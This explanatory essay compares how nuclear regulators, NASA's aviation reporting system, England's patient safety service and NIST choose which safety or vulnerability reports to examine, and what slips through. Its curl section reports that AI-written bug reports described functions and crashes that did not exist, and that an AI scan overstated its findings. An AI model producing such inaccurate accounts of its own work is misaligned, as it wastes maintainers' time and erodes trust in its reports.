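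Such a small share is less alarming than it would be inside a plant, because each LER already contains the plant's own investigation. But an event with a low risk figure can still hold a useful lesson. At Palo Verde, a diesel generator's fuel pump failed on two occasions, each in a different reactor unit. Each time, staff tested the unit's other generator for the same fault. They realised later that the test itself made the second generator formally inoperable, because it put fuel gauges into service that were not qualified for an earthquake. Both generators were therefore inoperable for 30 to 90 minutes. The analysts rejected the event because the plant's licence allowed two hours and because operators standing nearby could have isolated the gauges. That is a reasonable judgement of risk, but another plant might have a test with the same flaw and take longer to run it. The Clearinghouse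 is better placed to notice this, because it also considers whether a problem could occur elsewhere.

The NRC publishes the programme's results every year, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The funnel has had much the same shape for several years:

| Year | LERs | Screened out | Analysed as potential precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 289 | 62 |
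| 2017 | 323 | 273 | 48 |
| 2018 | 253 | 215 | 38 |
| 2019 | 218 | 183 | 35 |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 19 |
| 2024 | 165 | 141 | 24 |

(In 2016 and 2017 the last two columns fall one or two short of the total.) The 2023 figures come from the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024), and the 2024 figures from its *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The number of LERs fell by 61% between 2016 and 2023, but the share screened out stayed between 82% and 86%. If the NRC had been selecting as many reports as its analysts had time for, the share screened out would have dropped as the reports became fewer. The criteria, not the analysts' capacity, seem to determine the selection. If so, any type of event that the criteria wrongly screen out would be missed every year, however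 much time the analysts had.

The number of precursors varies much more. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists six, and the NRC identified two in 2019 and ten in 2024. Nine of the ten came from LERs. The other, a diesel generator failure at Waterford in Louisiana, had no LER, so no screen of LERs could have found it. The NRC identified it from a preliminary inspection finding.

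Precursors also differ widely in risk, which a count doesn't show. Of the 118 that the NRC identified between 2010 and 2019, seven accounted for about half of the total calculated risk. Overlooking one of those seven would therefore matter more than overlooking a dozen ordinary ones.

### The Brunswick leak

In 2019, reactor coolant leaked at Unit 1 of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina after a reference line, a small pipe that serves the plant's measuring instruments, failed completely. The operators shut the reactor down in a controlled way, and no equipment lost its safety function. The plant sent a licensee event report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

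The precursor programme's rules screened out the report. An event qualifies only if it includes an initiating event, such as an automatic shutdown or a loss of power from the grid, or a loss of safety function. A controlled shutdown does not count as an initiating event. The crew's controlled shutdown therefore helped keep the leak out of the analysis, although it did not make the pipe failure less serious.

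The case would normally have ended there. But people who work on operating experience were paying it a lot of attention, and complete failures of this kind are rare, so the NRC had its analysts examine the event in detail as a training exercise. They calculated a CCDP of 1.37 in 100,000 for the Brunswick leak, more than four times the 3 in a million for each of the year's two official precursors.

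The leak still did not count as a precursor, because Brunswick's threshold for initiating events was 1.42 in 100,000. The leak fell short by less than 4%.

The threshold is that high because the NRC sets it separately for each plant when it assesses initiating events. For broken equipment, the threshold is an increase of 1 in a million at every plant. For initiating events, analysts calculate the CCDP of a standard mishap at the plant in question: the reactor permanently loses both its normal supply of feedwater and its condenser, which turns used steam back into water, while all the safety equipment works. The threshold is that figure or 1 in a million, whichever is higher. It is therefore higher at plants that depend heavily on feedwater and the condenser than at plants with strong backup systems. Browns Ferry's shutdown counted, so the plant's threshold cannot have been above about 3 in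 a million.

The NRC adopted the rule in 1988 to keep ordinary reactor shutdowns out of the results, and it does. It also makes some sense as a relative measure, because it selects events that were worse than a standard mishap at the same plant. For people living nearby, though, the absolute probability of core damage is what matters, and the threshold is highest at the plants where the standard mishap is most dangerous. An event at one of these plants can come closer to core damage than anything on the year's list and still be left off.

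A 4% gap also means very little in this kind of calculation. Wheatley and colleagues note that risk estimates for different plants can differ by a factor of 100 because both the plants and the methods differ. Some of this uncertainty should cancel out at Brunswick, where the leak's risk estimate and the threshold come from analyses of the same plant. Even so, a slightly different assumption about how the crew would respond could have put the leak on the other side of the threshold.

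The NRC reported that in 2019, for the second year in a row, it had found no precursors with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or more. The Brunswick leak would have been one if it had been included, and it would have added almost 14 in a million to the two official precursors' combined 6 in a million.

Waterford had a similar case in March 2024, but this event passed the first screen. A transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire burned for 41 minutes and badly damaged a second transformer, so one set of safety equipment had to run on its diesel generator. The feedwater valves then failed to adjust automatically, and the reactor cooled enough to trigger an emergency injection signal before the operators corrected the flow. The NRC estimated the CCDP at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count the event. That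 same year, it counted a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant with a CCDP of 4 in a million.

The two NRC screens can give different results for such events. LIC-401 sets the CCDP threshold at 1 in a million for every plant, so Waterford's fire and Brunswick's leak would both have met the numerical criterion for Level 2. Brunswick's CCDP was nearly 14 times the threshold. But someone has to calculate the CCDP first, and analysts did so for Brunswick only because the event made a good exercise. Most of the other LERs that reviewers screened out that year have no CCDP.

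### The industry's own screen

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island, partly so that plants would learn from each other's events. INPO described its method in *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982). Plants sent copies of their licensee event reports (LERs) directly to INPO, about 5,000 a year at that time.

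That total reflects reporting rules as much as safety. Plants had sent only 900 LERs in 1973, and INPO attributed the increase mainly to stricter reporting requirements and a growing number of reactors. The few hundred LERs a year in the late 2010s therefore do not by themselves show that plants had become many times safer.

An INPO reviewer used a one-page sheet to put each event in one of three categories. An event was significant if, for example, two failures had a common cause, it unfolded very differently from what engineers would expect, or it could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions. It was conditionally significant if a question about it needed an answer, such as whether a single failure had breached a pressure boundary. It was not significant if it was, say, a minor leak or a slightly misadjusted instrument. The Brunswick leak would probably have prompted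 the question about the pressure boundary, even though the shutdown was controlled and all the safety equipment worked.

INPO also had a safeguard that LIC-401 lacks. If the first reviewer judged an LER not significant, a second, independent reviewer screened it again, and INPO closed the report only if both agreed. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 20% of the significant events. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook only 4%. In practice the figure would be higher, because both reviewers read the same report and neither sees important details that the plant left out. INPO partly dealt with this by telephoning the plant when a report was unclear. Reports that the first reviewer selected needed no second screening, which saved work, and the analysis that followed would reveal a mistaken selection.

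INPO estimated that 3–4% of events reached what it called action analysis, in which staff studied the event and decided what other plants should do. At 5,000 LERs a year, that would be 150 to 200 events. For some of these, INPO sent all plants a report with recommendations, coloured red, yellow or green according to how soon plants should read it. INPO left out events that the NRC or a manufacturer was already handling adequately, much as the Clearinghouse does. To find patterns among all the reports, including those it had screened out, INPO kept a searchable computer file of LER abstracts and wrote a trend report every six months.

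### The international database

The IAEA's International Reporting System (IRS) collects event reports from national regulators, so a plant's report has to pass several selections to reach it. According to Wheatley and colleagues, thousands of low-level events stay within the company that runs the plant, several events with consequences go to the national regulator, and only the few significant ones need to go to other countries.

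By 2018 the IRS held about 4,000 events from all countries, but reporting practices varied by country. The same researchers built an open database of about 900 events from other sources, and it shows how much such differences can distort a collection. North America accounts for 55% of the database's safety-relevant power plant events but only 29% of the world's reactor operating experience. Northern and Western Europe account for 23% of the events and 37% of the experience. American reactors may have had somewhat more trouble, but a more likely reason for most of the gap is that the NRC publishes its event reports while many other regulators release much less.

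Only about 400 of the events in the IRS have an INES rating, so the Clearinghouse cannot apply the rating criterion in LIC-401 to the other 90%. The scale also limits near misses to a 3, however close they came to disaster, while an event that releases a little radioactive material outside the plant can get a 4 even with no fuel damage and no measurable consequences. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should rate a 6 on risk alone. They give the example of Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from the plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. The same tsunami flooded Daini, which escaped an accident through skilled management and because one of its external power lines happened to survive.

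## Aviation, patient safety and software flaws: other rules for choosing

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other US aviation staff sent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System 106,087 reports in 2023, nearly 770 times the 138 licensee event reports that nuclear plants sent the NRC that year. NASA's screeners also have less information about each event, because a pilot's report is usually one person's account of a flight, unsupported by an investigation.

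Organisations with this much to read tend to use simpler rules than the NRC's. At NASA, experts read every report but fully process only some. In England's health service, clinicians read the reports of the worst harm. Staff at the US government's database of software flaws analyse only the classes of flaw on a published list.

### NASA reads everything and processes a part

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 because of a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance on the approach to Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, recounts that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way six weeks earlier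 and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to December 2023, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They give the report a broad category, which NASA keeps for every report, and decide how much more work it needs. They also match reports of the same event, so accounts from two pilots and a controller become one record.

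If the analysts select a report, one of them codes it in detail and may phone the person who sent it. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, checks the coding and adds the record to a public database. It then destroys the original. This protects the reporter, but nobody can contact them later with further questions.

The analysts choose reports mainly by safety content, but some subjects get special treatment. According to Hooey, the system's director, in October 2021 staff were fully processing every report about drones or hazardous materials and had fully processed 2,270 reports related to COVID-19. A watch list covered the Boeing 737 Max, cabin fumes and GPS interference.

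Hooey's predecessor, Linda Connell, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports. The article is undated, but Hooey had taken over by October 2021, so the figure is at least five years old. NASA's 2023 briefing describes how reports are selected but doesn't give the share. Connell also said that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records. If that continued, the share has probably fallen.

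Connell had about ten part-time experts. At the 2023 rate of 408 reports per working day, with two readers for each report, each person on a team of that size would have to do about 82 readings a day. Even full-time staff would have less than six minutes per reading, with no time left for coding. NASA may well have more analysts now, but "two experts read every report" can mean that each reading is very quick.

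The most urgent product of this reading is an alert, which NASA sends to whoever can fix a hazard, such as the FAA, an airport or a chart publisher. Time-critical hazards go out as alert bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices. NASA also discusses some hazards with the FAA in a monthly call, but it can't order anyone to act. In one case, a pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wing tips) added after manufacture. The FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal safety review.

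The number of alerts NASA issues each year has hardly changed as reports have multiplied. NASA's totals work out to about 156 alerts a year up to the end of 2013, when it received an average of some 30,000 reports a year, and about 156 a year from 2014 to 2023, when it received an average of 93,000. At the NRC, by contrast, the share of reports that passed the screen stayed about the same when the volume changed. NASA's totals fit two explanations. Its staff may have time for only so many alerts, or the extra reports may mostly describe hazards that NASA already knows about. Ten pilots' complaints about one badly marked taxiway, for example, justify only one alert.

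Reading every report helps keep analysts from dismissing a dangerous event because it ended well, but it works less well for hazards that look ordinary in any single report. Matching groups reports by event, not by cause, and analysts can search for a report without detailed coding only by its broad category. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify reports, so an analyst can easily miss whatever the pilot misunderstood or left out.

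The selection also distorts the public database. Suppose pilots send 100 reports about drones and 100 about confusing charts, and NASA processes all the drone reports but only 20 of the chart reports. Someone counting records would conclude that drones cause five times as much trouble as confusing charts. NASA has partly addressed this for general aviation by removing identifying details from every report and making more than 40,000 available for analysis, presumably including many it never fully coded.

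### England reads the reports of worst harm

England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) collected reports of patient safety incidents from hospitals and other health providers. Hospitals finished moving to its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), in 2024. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, providers must now connect to the new service but still decide for themselves which events to record, except for deaths or severe harm that they have a legal or regulatory duty to notify. As at nuclear plants, a rising number of reports can be a good sign. In *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2021), NHS England attributes increases to a better reporting culture.

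A national team of clinicians looks for new or under-recognised problems that may need action across the country. According to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, the team reviews around 32,000 records a year. These include events that staff recorded as causing death or severe harm, events that meet other thresholds for clinical review, and selected serious incidents from a separate system. They also include confirmed and potential "Never Events", which are mistakes that providers should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The figure dates from the changeover between the old system and the new one, when the team was using both.

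The NRLS was receiving roughly two million reports a year by then, so the clinicians were reading between 1% and 2% of them. The rest, mostly reports of no, low or moderate harm, went into the national statistics. The hospital where an event happened could still investigate it, but national clinicians generally did not read these reports individually.

NASA's rule would take a lot of staff time at this volume. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every one of two million reports, the reading would take about 333,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of some 200 people. A severity filter takes almost no staff time, since the person who records the event has already graded the harm. It also ensures that a death is not lost among thousands of reports of missing paperwork.

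The weakness of filtering by harm is that harm depends partly on luck. In an invented example, two drugs come in nearly identical syringes, and nurses across England confuse them 100 times in a year. In 90 cases someone notices before the injection, in nine the patient has a mild reaction, and in one the patient dies. The national clinicians read only the report of the death. They may work out that the similar syringes caused the mistake, but they have no sign that it happened 99 other times. They also don't learn how staff caught the mistake in 90 cases, which might be the most useful thing to tell other hospitals.

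Never Events partly make up for this, because an event can qualify even if the patient comes to no harm. But that kind of mistake must already be on the list, so this doesn't help with new hazards, which the team most wants to find.

The grades are also uncertain. The old system combined physical and psychological harm in one grade, while the new one records them separately. National guidance, in a copy published by Happy Healthy Lives, advises staff to consider the patient's view of the harm where practical. According to an explanation reproduced by the charity Patient Safety Learning, NHS England leaves the psychological grades out of its quarterly data because confidence in them is still low. The physical grade can also be wrong if staff record it before the consequences are clear. An event graded as moderate harm may need a higher grade if the patient later dies, and the filter works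 only if someone updates it.

### The National Vulnerability Database publishes a list

A security flaw in software normally gets a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists these flaws in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST analysts then "enrich" the entries, mainly by adding a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies use this information to decide which flaws to fix first.

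NIST used to aim to enrich every entry, but it fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. By April 2025 its team had stabilised after a year of internal turmoil, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* reported that new submissions were still pushing the backlog up sharply. NIST (2026) reported that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier.

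On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up the aim of full coverage. It now gives priority to three classes of flaw, which The Hacker News (2026) lists:

- flaws in a government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a presidential executive order defines it

NIST aims to enrich flaws in the first class within one business day, according to ITPro. It still lists all other flaws, but labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for analyzing them. It also moved the backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and will consider them only as resources allow. NIST didn't give the size of this backlog or the share of new flaws that meet the criteria in its announcement.

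The list protects NIST from spending weeks on obscure products while attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used one. It is also unusually open, because anyone can look up a flaw and see that NIST has not analysed it, while a hospital patient cannot easily tell whether a national clinician read the report of their injury. Security companies can then analyse the flaws that NIST has not.

But the three criteria don't include severity. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine still gets the lowest priority if nobody is known to have exploited it and the software is neither officially defined as critical nor used by the federal government. A flaw enters the catalogue of exploited flaws only after an attack, so the catalogue can't help the first victims. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some potentially high-impact flaws, and lets users request an analysis by email.

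NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already given one. This avoids duplicate work but removes a second opinion. Some of these organisations developed the software themselves and may have a reason to rate its flaws low, like the departments that rate their own problems at a nuclear plant.

### What machine-written reports did to curl

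Developers have their own problem screening reports before a flaw reaches NIST. AI's effect on these reports is unusually well documented for curl, a free program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports his team receives. The figures cover only one project, and he is describing his own workload, but he has revised his view several times as the reports changed.

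In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Of the first 477 reports, about 15% were real vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither. The useless reports did little damage at first because the team could reject most of them in minutes. Then people began to submit AI-written reports describing functions and crashes that did not exist. By mid-2025 these made up about 20% of submissions. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities fell below 5% that year.

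The false reports took a lot of time because they looked serious. Three or four members of a seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every one. In a week with eight such reports, that comes to between 12 and 96 hours of work, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending false reports.

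The false reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, when curl returned to the HackerOne reporting platform. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. Most of the reports were now accurate. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI to some extent. He credits better tools for the improvement, which other projects also saw, so ending the payments was probably not the main cause.

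Good reports take longer to screen than bad ones because they are long and technically detailed, and the team has to decide whether a real fault is also a security problem. In slides for a talk called *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg put the screening time at hours to days per report. Screeners in many fields save time by rejecting vague or badly written reports, but that no longer works when every report is fluent and comes with a working demonstration.

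AI systems still overrate what they find. In November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an automated scan that the project had asked for. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. One of the four recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the claims, compared with an average of about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

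Other maintainers describe similar pressure. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three widely used pieces of free software, agreed with Stenberg in a discussion that Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* covered. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. He argues that keeping such flaws secret during repair achieves little, because anyone with the same tools can find them again the next day.

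### Closing the door, then filtering by severity

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. No emergency followed. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but said it was too early to know whether anyone had exploited a flaw in the meantime. The lack of an emergency is weak evidence that closing was safe, because the team had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, and a month without an emergency was likely whether or not anyone was reading reports.

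Reports kept pouring in, and on 26 October the project adopted a severity filter. Reporters must now post flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, and the team could usually see this quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. In return, he hopes outsiders will help assess and fix them.

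This severity filter is unusual because lower-rated reports can get more readers than higher-rated ones. If the team underrates a flaw, someone else may notice, whereas in the English system a report the filter leaves out only goes into the statistics.

Stenberg is not very worried that someone will mistakenly post a dangerous flaw in public, because researchers almost never understate what they have found. This is plausible for people who want credit for a discovery, but the curl team could also underrate a flaw, and it now has a strong reason to rate flaws low. The CVE rules limit this risk a little, because a researcher can appeal if the project refuses to recognise a real vulnerability, and another body can then issue the identifier.

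### One near miss under each rule

| | NASA | England's health service | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Read every report, fully process some | Read reports of the worst harm | Analyse listed classes of flaw |
| Volume | 106,087 reports in 2023 | Roughly two million reports a year | Nearly 42,000 flaws analysed in 2025, with submissions growing faster |
| Staff | Two expert readers per report; about ten part-time experts under Connell | A national team of clinicians | No published number |
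| Share selected | 20% at some time before October 2021 | Between 1% and 2% | No published share |
| Protects against | Dismissing a hazard because nobody got hurt | Losing a death among minor reports | Neglecting flaws that attackers are already using |
| Blind to | Patterns across reports that each look ordinary | Harmless events that share a cause with fatal ones | Serious flaws outside the listed classes |

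The United crew's near miss in 1974 shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Under NASA's rule, two experts would have read the report within days. They might have blamed the crew, but they would have had the chance to notice that the clearance was easy to misunderstand. Under a severity filter, the report would only have been counted in the statistics, because the aircraft landed safely. A list like NIST's would have included it only if its compilers already considered unclear clearances a critical class, or after the TWA crash had shown that they could kill.

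The rules also differ in how much they depend on someone else's severity rating. NASA's analysts form their own view of each report. The English clinicians rely on a harm grade from the place where the event happened, and staff there may prefer a low grade. Bug hunters have the opposite incentive and tend to rate their findings too high, which wastes the screeners' time but seldom hides a serious flaw. So a severity filter is safer at curl than in a hospital, as long as the curl team's own ratings are sound.

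All three organisations make exceptions to their rules. NASA fully processes every report on certain subjects, the English team reads potential Never Events whatever the level of harm, and NIST accepts requests for analysis. NIST's exception is probably the least useful for finding missed flaws, because users have to suspect that a flaw matters before they would ask.

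## What is lost among the reports nobody examines

Most screened-out reports don't need further review. A loose handrail that has been reported fifty times needs a repair, not an investigation. But screeners who read reports one at a time, for a minute or two each, will miss some kinds of information more often than others, and some of what they miss concerns the causes of the worst accidents.

### Patterns across reports

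In March 2019 an emergency cooling system failed a test while Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia was starting up. Staff repaired it in about 14 hours. The plant's licence allowed 14 days, so the NRC's analysts did not count the failure as a precursor. They then found another report that a relay in the same unit had failed to switch some equipment to a different power supply. The relay had probably been faulty while the cooling system was, so the analysts had to assess the two faults together.

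Reviewers found the overlap between the two Hatch faults because they must search a plant's other reports whenever they study a potential precursor in detail, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020). The two faults together did not make a precursor. The search starts only from a report that has passed the first screen, so it would not have connected the two Hatch reports if reviewers had screened out both.

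Repeated failures of one part can also go unnoticed. The broken pipe connection at Limerick, which the analysts rejected as low risk, had leaked several times, and staff had replaced it six months before it broke. The risk figure was probably right for that one failure, but it doesn't show why the repairs kept failing.

Some patterns in safety reports are due to chance. In three consecutive annual reports, the NRC stated that precursors from diesel generator failures had been increasing over 20 years. In 2019 there were none for the first time in 20 years, and the trend was no longer statistically significant (chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about three times in ten). The numbers soon rose again. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 16 in three years, equal to the record set in 1990–1992, but still finds no significant trend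 over the decade. Precursors are so rare that a real change can take years to show. Minor reports are far more numerous and could reveal it sooner, if the plants code them consistently.

### Failures that fit no category

Someone has to write the codes before the failures happen, so a new kind of failure may have no code. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* describes how two members of a European airline's safety department coded 1,744 voluntary reports by pilots. They used a US military scheme with 61 categories for conditions that contribute to a mistake, such as fatigue or distraction. Fifteen categories matched no report, yet some reports described contributing conditions that none of the 61 covered.

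The two coders agreed almost perfectly on a random tenth of the reports, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Such scores, which organisations often use to show that their coding is sound, measure how consistently people apply a scheme. Two coders can agree perfectly while both put a new problem under the nearest old heading.

More reassuringly, the NRC stated in its precursor reports for both 2019 and 2024 that no new failure modes had appeared. But the first screen and the risk models both rely on known kinds of failure, and a rare kind can fall outside the screen's criteria, as the Brunswick leak did. The finding is therefore good evidence about the events that reach the analysts but weak evidence about the rest.

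### Human and organisational causes

In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee mistakenly closed a valve on one half of a cooling system while the other half was out of service for maintenance. For four minutes neither half could function. Inspectors classed this as a failure to follow procedures, with very low safety significance, and the precursor analysts accepted their assessment. The plant may have found out more, but "failure to follow procedures" doesn't explain why the operator chose the wrong valve.

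Inspectors learned more from a similarly minor event at the Cooper plant in Nebraska. In August 2022 a pump bearing overheated after about six hours of running because someone had overtightened a nut when replacing the pump. The inspectors found that the plant's work instructions had left out the manufacturer's directions for installing the bearing, so the plant knew what to change before anyone rebuilt another of these pumps.

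Causes of this kind are common among events that turned out to matter. Of the 74 precursors from degraded equipment between 2010 and 2019, the NRC attributed 23 to inadequate procedures, 21 to design deficiencies and 18 to an ineffective corrective action programme, the plant's own process for finding and fixing problems. The NRC took these causes from inspection findings, which record what a plant did wrong, so the figures may understate causes nobody could have controlled.

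Short reports are a poor source of information about organisational causes. The airline's coders used the military scheme, which also had categories for management and supervision, but they dropped those categories after a trial on 200 reports because they did not suit the material. A pilot describing a mistake knows what happened in the cockpit but may know little about how managers planned the training or the roster. The airline had also filed all these reports under "pilot error", so they would tend not to include events with obvious organisational causes.

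Confidentiality helped a little, with confidential reports mentioning an average of 1.76 contributing conditions, compared with 1.22 in the others. There was a bigger gap between types of mistake. Errors in carrying out a task accounted for 1,310 reports, while errors of judgement or decision-making accounted for only 152, under 9% of the total. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* cites a survey in which pilots said they were unlikely to report poor operational decisions, so the real share is probably higher. The few reports of such decisions are easy to overlook among so many about procedures, and a screener who selected reports in proportion to their numbers would learn very little about bad decisions.

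### Hidden defects

On 11 March 2019, staff at the Catawba plant in South Carolina locked a cooling water valve in what appeared to be the open position. The valve was closed because the coupling between it and its actuator had separated. Ten days later, operators started a diesel generator for its monthly test and noticed after about three minutes that no cooling water was reaching it. The fault lasted only ten days because the test required the water to flow.

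Other defects last much longer because nothing tests them, which probably helps explain why 18 of the 74 degraded conditions were at least a decade old. Fifteen of the 74 involved flood protection, which can be defective for decades without causing trouble until there is a flood.

Many of these defects may never have been reported, because nobody knew about them, so the figures don't show that screeners had rejected a report about each one. A low review rate contributes indirectly. An investigator's check for the same condition elsewhere is one of the few times anyone examines equipment that seems to be working. If the plant only codes and files the event, nobody makes that check.

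### The reporter who gives up

After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about problems with the control room, but the utility took no corrective action. In the early stages of the March 1979 accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, included the complaint among its findings on the control room's poor design.

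An organisation that ignores a report can lose later ones too. Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, surveyed doctors and nurses at hospitals in South Australia. About 60% of each group agreed that lack of feedback was a barrier to reporting, a higher share than for any other barrier. The survey recorded the reasons people give, and citing a lack of feedback is more comfortable than admitting embarrassment. But the finding matches what the IAEA hears from nuclear staff about reports disappearing into a "black hole".

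This loss is unusual because an organisation can reduce it without investigating more reports. Telling a nurse that her report was used only for statistics, and why, takes a few minutes. But only someone who has read the report can explain the decision believably.

### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island

The warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island are the standard example of reports that an organisation should have taken seriously. The accident depended on a misleading instrument reading. Reactors of this type control the pressure of their cooling water with a pressurizer, a tank partly full of water and partly full of steam. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor had enough water. If a relief valve on top of the tank sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure drops. Water elsewhere in the system then starts to boil, and the steam bubbles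 push water up into the pressurizer, so the level rises even though the reactor is losing water.

In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio relied on a rising water level and interfered with the pumps injecting emergency water. There was no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They saw the water level rising and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for over two hours, and much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve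 if the operators had left the water running. It estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion.

The commission found that three people had seen the danger more than a year earlier:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power.
- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
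- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large utility, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. His analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee.

Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the plants what their operators should do.

Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the 1977 event, so a lack of review did not cause this loss. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described companies that had failed to acquire enough safety information, to analyse it adequately, or to act on it. In this case the first two steps had largely worked, but nobody made sure that a reviewer's conclusion became an instruction to operators at other plants. A second or third investigation could easily have produced another memo and still no instruction.

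The usual objection is that the memo stands out only because of what happened later. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely and judged different facts to be relevant. An investigator who knows about Three Mile Island reads the 1977 documents in the same way. To judge the people involved fairly, we would need to know how many equally alarming memos they received about dangers that never materialised.

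This objection is weaker here than in many other cases. The engineer made his prediction before the accident, and his employer and the regulator could have understood it without hindsight. The three warnings were also consistent, although perhaps not independent, since the utility engineer's analysis had gone to both other organisations. The commission noted that a 1974 study of reactor risks implied that an accident like this should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years US plants had already run. The right response would also have taken little effort or money. The plants needed a clear instruction not to cut the emergency water on the basis of the pressurizer level, which would have been worth sending even if only one such memo in twenty was right.

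### The corroded reactor head

After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and recommend action to the rest of the agency. The commissioners approved it in July 1979, according to the NRC's *Task I.E*. By 1984 several other NRC offices also had procedures for evaluating events, and one was publishing studies of accident precursors based on a systematic review of plants' reports. In 1999 the NRC broke up the central office and divided its work between two others.

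Three years later, in March 2002, Davis-Besse was in trouble again. Workers repairing a nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a large cavity in the steel beside it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressure. According to the NRC, this was the most recent "significant" precursor, the programme's most serious class, as of the end of 2019.

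The NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988. At Davis-Besse, rust, a sign of it, had been clogging air monitor filters since 1999, and staff kept changing the filters. A busy screening committee might well send a recurring problem with such an easy fix to trending every time.

An initial NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the agency's reviews of operating experience generally did not look at trends in failures or the lessons from them. Ader, Barker and colleagues followed up with a full assessment, *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (2003). They found that the NRC was still collecting and screening reports, but did few evaluations of whether events were recurring or whether its earlier actions had worked. They called this a significant weakness.

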